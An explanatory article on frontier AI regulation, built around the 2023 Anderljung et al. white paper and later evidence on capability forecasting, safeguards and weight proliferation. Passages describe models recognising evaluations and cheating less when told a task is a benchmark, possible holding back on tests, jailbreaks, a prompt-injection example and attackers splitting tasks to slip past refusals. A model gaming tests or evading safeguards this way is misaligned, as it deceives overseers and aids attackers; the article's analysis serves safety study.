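# The three regulatory problems of frontier AI: unexpected capabilities, deployment safety and proliferation

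## The 2023 paper and its case for regulating developers

Frontier AI regulation places safety duties on the companies developing the most capable general-purpose AI models. These duties can apply before a model has any users, whereas many other AI laws and proposals focus on the setting in which a system is used, such as policing or a power grid.

*Frontier AI regulation: Managing emerging risks to public safety*, a white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), is an early and detailed argument for such rules. It appeared on 6 July, and the authors revised it that November. Markus Anderljung worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit in Oxford. His 23 co-authors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, from universities including Toronto, Cambridge and Harvard, from several think tanks, and from the law firm Akin Gump.

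The paper's twenty-four authors agreed less than their number suggests. According to a notice beside the author list, some contributors wrote and edited while others gave detailed feedback or attended a workshop on a draft, and authorship does not imply that a person or their employer endorses every claim. The company affiliations raise a separate worry, because firms that would be subject to the rules helped write the case for them. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager raised this themselves in *Frontier AI Regulation*, GovAI's short summary of the paper, where they called the suspicion of bias "healthy" and asked readers to take little for granted.

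### Models, weights and access

A foundation model is trained on broad data, and people can adapt it to many tasks. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are the best-known kind. To train a language model, a developer runs enormous amounts of text through it and adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, step by step so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. Once training ends, the weights are, for practical purposes, the model, so anyone who has a copy of them can run and modify it.

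Developers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the number of calculations it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in *Frontier AI Regulation* on the law and security site Lawfare, report that compute for notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. In mid-2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create, and the authors expected frontier models to cost hundreds of millions. Running a finished model costs far less. Only a few organisations can therefore make such a model, but many people can afford to use or misuse one, and much of the 2023 paper's argument depends on that difference.

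Changing a finished model is also cheap by comparison. Fine-tuning means training it further on a smaller set of data to alter what it does. For example, a team that wants to detect propaganda can fine-tune a general language model on a few thousand labelled examples.

People use a model in two ways. Most go through a company's service, either on a website or with software that sends requests to the company's servers. The weights never leave the company, which can read the requests, filter the answers, close an account or withdraw the model. Others have the weights themselves, so they can run the model on their own or rented machines and fine-tune it as they like. The developer does not see what they do and cannot take the copy back. A model whose weights anyone may download is called an open-weight model, though the 2023 paper uses the older term "open-source". In its summary of the 2026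 International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment published in February, the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) noted that misuse is harder to prevent and to trace when the weights are open.

### What counts as a frontier AI model

The 2023 paper defines a frontier AI model as a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. It gives four examples. A model might enable a non-expert to design and make new biological or chemical weapons, or produce persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader with hardly any instruction. It might also be able to carry out cyberattacks with catastrophic effects, or to evade human control by deceiving the people in charge of it. Each example concerns the danger that the model adds, so a model that only repeats weapon instructions that are already easy to find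 would not count.

The word "could" is deliberate. Regulators need to know whether a planned model falls under the rules before the developer builds it, and in 2023 nobody had a rigorous way to predict what a planned model would be able to do. A definition limited to proven dangers would take effect only once the dangerous model existed. The authors admitted that "could" also has a drawback, because somebody has to judge how likely the danger is before there is a model to test. Some of them would have preferred to define the category by the developer's aim, so that it covered any attempt to push general AI capabilities beyond what exists. An appendix considers several definitions that a law might use, including a threshold of training compute, but the authors found none of them fully satisfying.

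The definition excludes narrow models, even dangerous ones, but includes foundation models that someone could fine-tune into dangerous narrow ones. A model built only to find new toxins could do great harm, but its developer knows what it is for. Existing law, or a new law aimed at that one activity, can cover a developer who foresaw the harm, and a court will more easily hold that developer liable. The developer of a foundation model may produce the same ability without wanting or noticing it. This reasoning works well for a toxin generator but less well for a biology model that scientists build in good faith to design medicines, because its developer may be as surprised as anyone by the harm it could do. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 did cover such models, setting a lower reporting threshold for those trained on biological sequence data. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance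 2026* (2026) also includes models at the frontier of a specialised domain, along with agents and robots built on them.

Other writers define the frontier by comparison with existing models. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023), published two months before the 2023 paper, loosely described frontier models as those that come close to or exceed the average capabilities of the most capable existing models and that differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024 also used a relative definition. So did Schuett in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), although he was one of the 2023 paper's 24 authors. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) compares the competing definitions and concludes that there is still no agreed definition.

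The choice of definition affects which models a regulator would cover. Under a relative definition, some models are always at the frontier, even if all of them are harmless, and a dangerous model drops out of the category when better ones overtake it. The 2023 definition includes a model for as long as it is dangerous, so the category can be empty, and a model may leave it if society's defences improve.

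The 2023 paper said that no broadly capable model to date appeared to have sufficiently dangerous capabilities, and its concern was the next generation. Two years later, developers had begun to treat their own products as possible members of the category. In July 2025, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* announced that the company would treat its new agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a level in its internal scheme for rating dangerous abilities, and would activate the matching safeguards. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, multiple companies strengthened safeguards in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. That reasoning is close to the 2023 definition, which covers models that "could" have dangerous capabilities.

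For cyberattacks the evidence is more direct. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model as the company's first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's criteria, a model reaches that level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a stated goal. Its successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, have the same rating in the November system card that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The rating measures ability, and OpenAI's safeguards limit the public's access to that ability, so the rating is not evidence that anyone has been harmed. But the 2023 definition depends only on ability, and GPT-6 Astra meets it by OpenAI's own account.

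### Three problems, one model

The case for special rules rests on three problems. The unexpected capabilities problem is that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected, both during development and after deployment. The deployment safety problem is that it is hard to prevent a deployed model from causing harm, especially through misuse. The proliferation problem is that a model's capabilities can spread quickly to people regulators cannot reach.

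The three problems are easiest to understand together, in a single example. Suppose a company trains a model on text and computer code. It tests whether the model can help with pathogens and common kinds of hacking, finds little to worry about, and offers the model to the public through a website. Nobody checks whether the model can find flaws in the software that runs water-treatment plants, because a general model might do far too many things to test them all. A check might have found nothing anyway, since the model on its own is bad at this. Four months later, a user connects it to a program that simulates industrial controllers. The model can now try an attack, observe that it fails and try again, and it soon succeeds. Its weights have not changed since release. The 2023 paper calls the user's addition a post-deployment enhancement, and the company's tests did not cover it.

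The safeguards do not cover it either. The company trained the model to refuse requests about pathogens and malware, and its filters check for the same subjects. A request to check a pump controller's code for faults triggers neither safeguard, and most people who send one are engineers doing their jobs. Even when the company learns of the misuse, a refusal broad enough to stop the attacker will also stop the engineers, because the harm depends on the sender's purpose, which the company cannot see.

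Up to this point, the company can still retrain the model, demand proof of identity from people who want this kind of help, or take the model offline. These measures are enough only if the sole copy of the weights is on its own servers. If it published the weights on the first day, or a thief copied them in the second month, the other copies keep the new ability and the company can't correct them. The company also had no particular reason to guard the weights closely, because its tests had found nothing that called for it. A developer may therefore find out how much it mattered to keep a model from spreading only after the model has spread. The authors make this point in a footnote, and it may be the most important link between the problems.

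The story would be much less alarming if any one of the three problems were absent. If the company had known about the ability beforehand, it could have held the model back or warned the water utilities. If safeguards reliably stopped attackers, a surprise would matter less, and if no copies were in circulation, the company could correct its mistake. The story doesn't establish how often all three problems occur in one real model, which is an empirical question. Researchers dispute even the first step, whether new abilities appear as suddenly as the authors feared.

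### Why rules on use are not enough

A rule on use works best when the regulator knows who the users are and what could go wrong. Hospitals, banks and grid operators have addresses, licences and lawyers, so inspectors can visit them and fines can deter them. In the imagined case, a rule for water utilities might usefully make the plants more careful with AI, but it would not apply to the attacker. The 2023 paper likewise notes that criminals, terrorists and hostile states are much harder to regulate than companies in a domestic industry. Attacking a water plant is already a crime, but criminal law mostly works after the event, and the paper supports frontier rules only for harms so serious that a remedy afterwards would be insufficient.

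Unknown capabilities create a second gap. An official needs some idea of the danger to write a rule for a sector, and the water regulator in the story had no reason to think about a general-purpose chatbot.

Rules on use still have value, and Anderljung and Korinek gave them a good deal of credit. Such rules act close to the harm, and some work whichever model a criminal has used. If companies that make DNA to order screen their customers' requests, they can stop a dangerous sequence wherever the design came from. Anderljung and Korinek wanted an arrangement like the one in aviation, where the US regulator approves a new aircraft before it flies and other rules cover the pilots, maintenance, passengers and landing sites. The comparison illustrates the idea of layers well, but it somewhat overstates how well the first layer would work for AI, because an aircraft inspector knows what an aircraft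 is for and has a long record of crashes to learn from, while an inspector of a frontier model has neither advantage.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reached the same conclusion within weeks. In a July 2023 submission, CNAS (2023) called for dedicated guardrails on top of sector-specific regulation, arguing that frontier models develop new capabilities unpredictably and are hard to make reliably safe. This is hardly independent support, since Anderljung and another of the 24 authors, Tim Fist, were affiliated with CNAS.

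From these gaps, "Frontier AI Regulation" concludes that regulation has to apply at three points: during development, at deployment, and after release. It has to cover development because someone can steal the weights before release, and because a company may use a model heavily internally without ever releasing it. Some precautions, such as leaving certain material out of the training data, are also possible only at this stage. Deployment is the time to decide, based on test results, whether to release the model and with which safeguards. After release, new tools and fine-tuning methods can make the original assessment out of date, so the developer has to keep monitoring the model and repeat the assessment. The paper considers licensing as one of several ways to enforce these requirements, warranted only for the riskiest activities.

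The case for regulating developers depends on there being few of them. As long as a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, a regulator needs to supervise only a handful of well-funded companies, and everyone else can carry on much as before. The paper accepts that this might change, and that if millions of people could afford to build such models, more of the effort might have to go into regulating use and defending against attacks.

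The proposal also contains a tension, because the harder it is to foresee what a model can do, the more reason there is to test it before release and the less reason there is to trust a test that finds nothing. The paper proposes continuing to test after release and keeping the power to withdraw a model, but a developer has that power only while nobody else holds the weights.

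## Unexpected capabilities: why developers may not know what a model can do

Anderljung and colleagues make three claims when they write that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and undetected. A developer may be unable to predict, before training, what a model will be able to do. The developer may test the finished model and miss an ability that is already there. Or the model may lack the ability at release and gain it later, when a user adds a tool or trains the model further.

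The difference matters to regulators because mandatory testing before release can make up for poor prediction, but not for abilities that the tests miss or that users add later. The evidence for the three claims also differs in strength, and most academic debate has been about prediction.

### What scaling laws forecast

A language model learns by guessing the next token (a word or part of a word) in a piece of text. For each guess, it spreads probability over all the tokens in its vocabulary. The training program calculates the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69, and at 0.9 it is about 0.11. The average loss over a large body of text measures how well the model predicts text in general.

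A model's average loss falls very regularly as developers add compute, data and weights. The curve is close to a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by roughly the same proportion. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws. A developer can train a few small models, fit a curve to their losses and forecast the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it.

But a model could improve greatly at a subject like industrial control systems while its average loss hardly moved, because text about that subject is a tiny part of its training data. A developer can therefore forecast that the next model will predict text better without knowing whether it will be able to attack a pump controller. Larger models have even done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, although Anderljung and colleagues note that further scaling reversed some of those results.

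### Do abilities appear suddenly?

The best-known evidence for sudden change comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022), which calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Typically, models score no better than chance on a task up to a certain size, and far better beyond it. The tasks included unscrambling words, answering questions in Farsi and doing modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock.

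In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that these jumps might be an artifact of how researchers score the tests. Many tests give credit only for completely correct answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reproduces their central comparison, in which the jump appears under an all-or-nothing score and disappears under a smooth one.

Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long, and the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is *p*¹⁰.

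| Chance that each token is right | Average number of tokens right, out of ten | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |

Between the first and second rows, the model goes from five correct tokens to eight, but its exact-match score rises by only 11 percentage points. Between the second row and the last, it gains only one and a half tokens and the score rises by 49 points, although nothing sudden has happened inside the model. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) adds that the effect looks stronger when researchers have only a few models to plot, because the points can fall on either side of the steep part of the curve.

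Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. They rescored three tasks on which models write out an answer, using measures that give partial credit, and the jump remained under every measure. They concluded that exact-match scoring could not fully explain the jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, likewise argues that the mirage explanation fails on modular arithmetic and several other tasks.

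A score that improves smoothly can also be misleading. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) criticises the use of the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. Suppose a test has four options per question, each right equally often. A model that puts all its probability on option A every time averages 1.5, while a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The second score is twice as good, but neither model can tell a right answer from a wrong one. A researcher who relied on this measure could therefore see steady progress in models that had not gained the ability being tested.

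*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes two further positions. Du and colleagues hold that abilities appear when a model's loss falls below a threshold, whichever score researchers use. Lu and colleagues attribute the supposedly emergent abilities to a mixture of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning, which is the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt. If Du and colleagues are right, a developer who knows the threshold for a task can use a forecast of the loss to predict when the ability will appear. However, finding the threshold usually requires training a model that has already passed it.

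The appendix to the 2023 paper gives a reply that is more useful for safety. It argues that all-or-nothing success is often what matters, since a self-driving car either crashes or does not, and a solution to an equation is right or wrong. It adds that a smooth measure helps a forecaster only if the forecaster knows which one to use. A wrong answer in mathematics might count as nearly right because the number is close, or because the solver made only one mistake, such as multiplying instead of dividing. These two measures can give different forecasts, and often nobody knows beforehand which will be accurate.

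The mirage argument therefore weakens the claim that models change abruptly inside more than it weakens the claim that developers will be surprised. It does suggest that developers can watch for known dangers by splitting a dangerous task into steps and tracking a model's progress on each, but they can't do this for a danger that nobody has thought of.

### How well forecasts work now

Researchers now understand capability forecasting better, but it is still unreliable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on whether the loss of small models predicts the task scores of larger ones. Scores closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

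Training data is one reason developers may not know what a model can do. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) points out that two models trained with the same compute on different mixtures of text can perform differently on the same task. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that loss corresponds to capability as long as the training data stays fixed, even when developers change the model's design. It also concludes that well-chosen measures reduce the irregularity but do not remove it. When a company tries to improve its data from one model to the next, it loses some of the regularity that forecasts depend on.

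*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports the most encouraging result, from a neural network trained to make the forecasts. The network predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with a mean error of 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve, and it worked for model families that were not in its training data. However, it relies partly on a model's accuracy earlier in training, so it can forecast scores only on tests that already exist and have been run on that model.

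"Unpredictable" is thus too strong a word for many familiar skills. The 2023 paper's concern still applies to abilities that are new or that nobody is measuring, which are the ones regulators would most want to be warned about.

### Why tests miss abilities

Poor forecasts would matter less if developers could test the finished model thoroughly, but Anderljung and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to test every task at which a foundation model might excel. Testers therefore look for the dangers they already know about.

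Even when a model fails a task that the testers chose, it may be able to do the task if prompted differently. This can go unnoticed for years. OpenAI announced the language model GPT-3 in May 2020, and in 2022 researchers found that it solved many more reasoning problems if the user simply told it to think step by step. The instruction does not change the model's weights. It makes the model write out intermediate results, which later steps can build on because the model produces each new token from all the text before it. Users could have given this instruction from the start, and a tester who asked only for the final answer would have underestimated the model.

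Faults can stay hidden just as long. Years after GPT-3's release, a user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction in a way nobody had documented.

Companies have partly relied on their customers to discover what a model can do. The 2023 paper quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that a developer has to deploy a model to a million people before discovering some of its abilities. Releasing a model to one group of users at a time reduces the risk, but a user who discovers a dangerous ability may want to use it.

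### How abilities grow after release

Some of a model's abilities appear only after release, so developers cannot find them beforehand. The 2023 paper's term "post-deployment enhancement" covers several kinds of change that can add such abilities. Fine-tuning alters the model's weights, whereas tools leave the weights unchanged and compensate for the model's weaknesses. A language model that is unreliable at long multiplication can use a calculator, and one that lacks recent facts can use a search engine. A larger program built around the model can split up a task, carry out each part and feed the results back. Developers can also use one model to write and compare prompts until they find the one that works best for a task.

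These additions improve independently of the model. In 2023, most available tools were built for human users. The paper predicted that companies would start making tools for models, which would speed up the gains.

Spending more on a test can also reveal more capability, because a model that works longer on a problem often gets further. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through simulated cyberattacks with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that performance was still rising at that limit and that AISI expected it to keep rising beyond it. Such a result is a lower bound on what the model can do, because an attacker may have better tools and prompts or a larger budget than the testers had.

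### When a model recognises the test

A newer difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. The 2023 paper mentioned, as a long-run worry, that models might behave differently in tests and in use. By December 2026 this had become a practical problem for testers. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 also gives this figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

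A model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, and even if it does, its behaviour may not change. Anthropic has tried to measure whether such awareness affects behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the company examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits of its behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge linked awareness of the test to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post mainly criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction.

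A small experiment suggests how large this effect might be. The LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a test of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. A tester who had seen only the second figure would have underestimated the cheating by a factor of about five. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Peralice spent only a couple of days on the work and called it very tentative, and the comparison uses a single artificial task.

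Evaluation awareness affects some test results much more than others. Good behaviour becomes weaker evidence, since the model may behave well because it has recognised the test, but bad behaviour should still count. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Their recommendation followed an incident that affected real people. In tests of ability, a high score remains informative because a model cannot fake success at a hard task, but a low score might mean that the model held back. The 96% figure comes from a test of behaviour, so it is not evidence that Mythos 5.2 hides its abilities, but it gives testers a reason to check.

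### Where the Mythos models' cyber skills came from

These claims can be checked against a plainly dangerous capability of the Mythos models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but decided against a general release, largely because it was so good at attacking software. Anthropic gave access to organisations that maintain important software, through its Project Glasswing programme, so they could find and repair flaws first.

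Anthropic says it did not explicitly train the model for these skills, and that they followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a newsletter article, makes the stronger claim that the company did not train the model on security-related tasks. But the training data included public web pages, which contain a great deal about software flaws, and learning to repair code involves learning to find what is wrong with it. Even if the skills were unintended, they were closely related to what the company was trying to improve.

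The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI found strong attack skills in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as well as in Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and that the institute sees such skills as increasingly a by-product of general progress.

It is harder to establish whether Anthropic predicted the skills. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview records that early signs during training pointed to very strong general capabilities, which worried the company enough that it held a 24-hour internal review before letting its staff use an early version widely. The card says the model demonstrated the leap in cyber skills in testing, where it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic's announcement of Project Glasswing (2026) similarly refers to capabilities that the company had "observed". *Measuring LLMs'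 ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's greatest concern from its internal tests was the model's ability to turn flaws into working components of an attack and then combine them into a complete one. This evidence suggests that Anthropic more likely discovered the skills than predicted them, although it may have made forecasts that it did not publish.

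AISI's tests show that how surprising a new capability seems depends on how it is measured. One test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of its 10 attempts. A solid improvement in the average number of steps thus appeared as a change from never to sometimes in completed attacks, much as in the ten-token example. A forecaster who had counted steps would have been less surprised, but only a completed attack takes over the whole network. The simulation had no active defenders, so the result does not establish that the model could successfully attack a well-protected company.

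Progress can also be fast without being unexpected, since an ability can double every few months as forecast. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own, measured against a fixed set of tests. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, which would nearly triple it in a year. By February 2026, the estimate was 4.7 months, which would increase the length almost sixfold in a year. Both trends implied rapid improvement, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded them, and AISI could not tell whether a new, faster trend had begun.

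*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the AI research group Epoch AI, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. This lead applies mainly to building attacks from known flaws. The evidence of a leap in finding flaws is weaker, because Project Glasswing also brought a surge in spending on the search. The model found only one minor flaw in curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined. The next model, Mythos 5, scored only modestly higher than Mythos Preview on cyber tasks, according to Anthropic, so a leap in one release need not be followed by another in the next.

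Extrapolating the trend would therefore have predicted the direction correctly but the date wrongly, and seven months can matter a good deal to the people who have to repair the software. Testing did better than forecasting here, since Anthropic found the skills before any public release. This was easier because testers already expected danger in this field, and AISI had been building harder tests for it since 2023. Even so, the size of the leap was easy to miss. The best models scored so close to the maximum on several benchmarks that their results barely differed, and some early comparisons used a weaker version of Mythos Preview, which made it look about equal to GPT-5.5.

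## Deployment safety and proliferation: preventing misuse before and after a model spreads

Anthropic learned of Claude Mythos Preview's attack capabilities before any public release, so it could decide who got the model and on what terms. It gave the preview to about 150 organisations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). In June 2026 the company released a related model, Claude Fable 5, to the public but kept Mythos itself restricted. The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026) describes Fable 5 as designed to block responses in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. These restrictions work only while the developer controls the weights, and it can lose that control quickly. Misuse is hard to prevent even while the developer has control.

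### The layers of protection

After the main training, the developer teaches the model to refuse by fine-tuning it on harmful requests paired with refusals, or by rewarding it for refusing. This changes the model's own weights. Filters are separate programs, often small AI models called classifiers, that read the user's request, the model's answer or both, and stop the exchange if they detect a forbidden subject.

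Other measures concern the user. For models that pose some severe risks but also have safe uses, Anderljung and colleagues suggest "Know-Your-Customer" rules like those in banking, which require a company to establish who its clients are. They also suggest limits on fine-tuning and close monitoring after release. Monitoring can reveal a pattern across many requests that no single request would show, and the company can then close the account.

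These layers support each other because an attacker can usually try more than once. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries a hundred times has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the company closes the account after five attempts, the chance falls to about 5%, unless the attacker can easily open another account.

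### Why safeguards fail

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Developers teach refusal through examples, and a request unlike any of them may not trigger a refusal. Because an attacker needs only one request that works, the developer has to prepare for every kind.

Hostile text can also reach a model from someone other than the user. A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's instructions and any document it reads as one sequence of tokens, and it cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from other text. In a prompt injection attack, someone disguises text as instructions from the user or developer. In an example from Anderljung and colleagues, an email assistant reads a message that looks ordinary to its recipient, but the model treats part of the text as an instruction to send the recipient's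 private data elsewhere. Checking users' identities does not prevent this attack, because the user is the victim.

Even a model that was never tricked would receive requests like the one about the pump controller, which an engineer and an attacker might word identically. Anderljung and colleagues give more everyday examples: persuasive text can be used in a company's internal newsletter or a propaganda campaign, and an edited photograph of a person can be art or disinformation. Blocking the harmful use usually hinders the legitimate one as well.

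This trade-off is severe because attackers are rare. Suppose 100 out of every million requests are malicious, and a filter catches 99% of those while wrongly stopping 1% of the rest. It stops 99 malicious requests and 9,999 legitimate ones. Fable 5's users noticed this problem soon after its launch. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic changed its approach after critics said it had quietly downgraded certain requests to the model.

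### How well safeguards hold up

AISI has also tried to break the safeguards of many leading models. Its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. A universal jailbreak overrides a model's safeguards across a range of harmful subjects, so the attacker does not need a new method for each request. For some models, the time needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours, according to Digital Watch's *UK report quantifies rapid advances in frontier AI capabilities*. The UK government's summary adds that protection still varied across companies, which matters because an attacker can choose the weakest.

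The International AI Safety Report's November 2025 update similarly reported that skilled attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed only about 7% of the time, which again shows the importance of limiting repeated attempts. The full report of February 2026 described combining several safeguards, known as defence in depth, as a response to the weaknesses of each.

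These safeguards came under unusual public pressure three days after Fable 5 launched, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. To comply, the company disabled both models for every customer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details, but the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak. Anthropic had seen a demonstration of the technique, which exposed a few minor, known software flaws. It objected that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

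The company also wrote that government, external and internal testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Compared with AISI's earlier results, this suggests considerable progress, although it is Anthropic's own account and the hours are not directly comparable. But Anthropic suspected that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was not yet possible.

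By 1 July both models were available again. Fable 5 had a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That figure covers only one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the model would resist a new one. During the suspension, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) had argued in *AI #173* that better filters could not solve the underlying problem because offensive and defensive coding skills overlap too much. On this view, a developer must either allow similar requests or remove much of the model's coding ability.

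In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used the company's coding tool against about thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. The attackers posed as a security firm testing defences and divided the operation into tasks that looked harmless on their own, so the model lacked the context that would have made their purpose obvious and did not refuse. Monitoring worked better, since Anthropic noticed the activity and closed the accounts, but only after some of the break-ins. The model also hindered the attackers by reporting passwords that did not work.

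A year later, Dario Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard" that it believes more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Companies have a reason to describe their safeguards as strong, so this admission is more credible than most of their statements about safety. The commercial sacrifice is harder to judge, since *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% after Amodei's announcement, which also covered a delay in training.

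### What changes when someone has a copy

Someone who copies a model's weights gets its trained refusals, which are part of the weights, but not the filters, identity checks or monitoring, which run on the developer's servers. They can then weaken the refusals by fine-tuning the model, and can retry a forbidden request as often as they like without losing access.

A copy is valuable because running a model takes much less computation than training it. A typical language model performs about two operations per weight to process one token, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, because the program also has to calculate how to adjust the weights. A model with *N* weights trained on *D* tokens therefore needs about 6*ND* operations to train, and about 2*N* to process each token afterwards.

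Training a model with 100 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Generating a thousand-token answer takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, six billion times less. Even an attempted cyberattack that used 100 million tokens, the limit in AISI's tests of Mythos Preview, would take 60,000 times less computation than training. At two bytes per weight, the model would occupy 200 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. Running it would require more than a home computer, but people can rent suitable machines by the hour.

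### Release, reproduction and theft

Anderljung and colleagues identify three ways capabilities spread. A developer can publish the weights, another group can build a model that performs at least as well, or someone can steal the weights. They give five examples and report how long each took.

| Original model | What happened next | Time |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, Nvidia's generator of realistic faces | Nvidia published the model, and its pictures later appeared on fake social media accounts | Immediate |
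| LLaMA, a language model from Meta | Meta gave approved researchers the weights, and users posted them on several websites against its terms | About one week |
| ChatGPT | Stanford researchers tried to recreate it with a model called Alpaca | About three months |
| GPT-3 | DeepMind developed Gopher, which did better on many tests | About seven months |
| AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's predictor of protein structures | Researchers built and published OpenFold, a similarly capable model | About two years |

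Some of these cases should worry regulators much more than others. Gopher shows that a wealthy rival could match GPT-3 within months, but DeepMind did not announce the model for another year, so the capability had hardly reached criminals. OpenFold mainly benefits biology, and DeepMind had itself published AlphaFold 2's code in 2021. LLaMA is more troubling because Meta had tried to limit access and lost control within a week. The paper acknowledges that its examples are not necessarily typical and that some may be beneficial or benign.

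Alpaca illustrates a cheap way to reproduce a model, now usually called distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. The Stanford team collected sample answers from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, and used them to fine-tune LLaMA for less than $600. That price did not include training LLaMA itself, whose weights Meta had already paid to produce. The method also worked less well than the table suggests. According to a footnote in the 2023 paper, the original Alpaca work and later research indicate that it does not match the larger model's capabilities. The Stanford team took Alpaca offline over concerns about cost and safety, but its code remained available.

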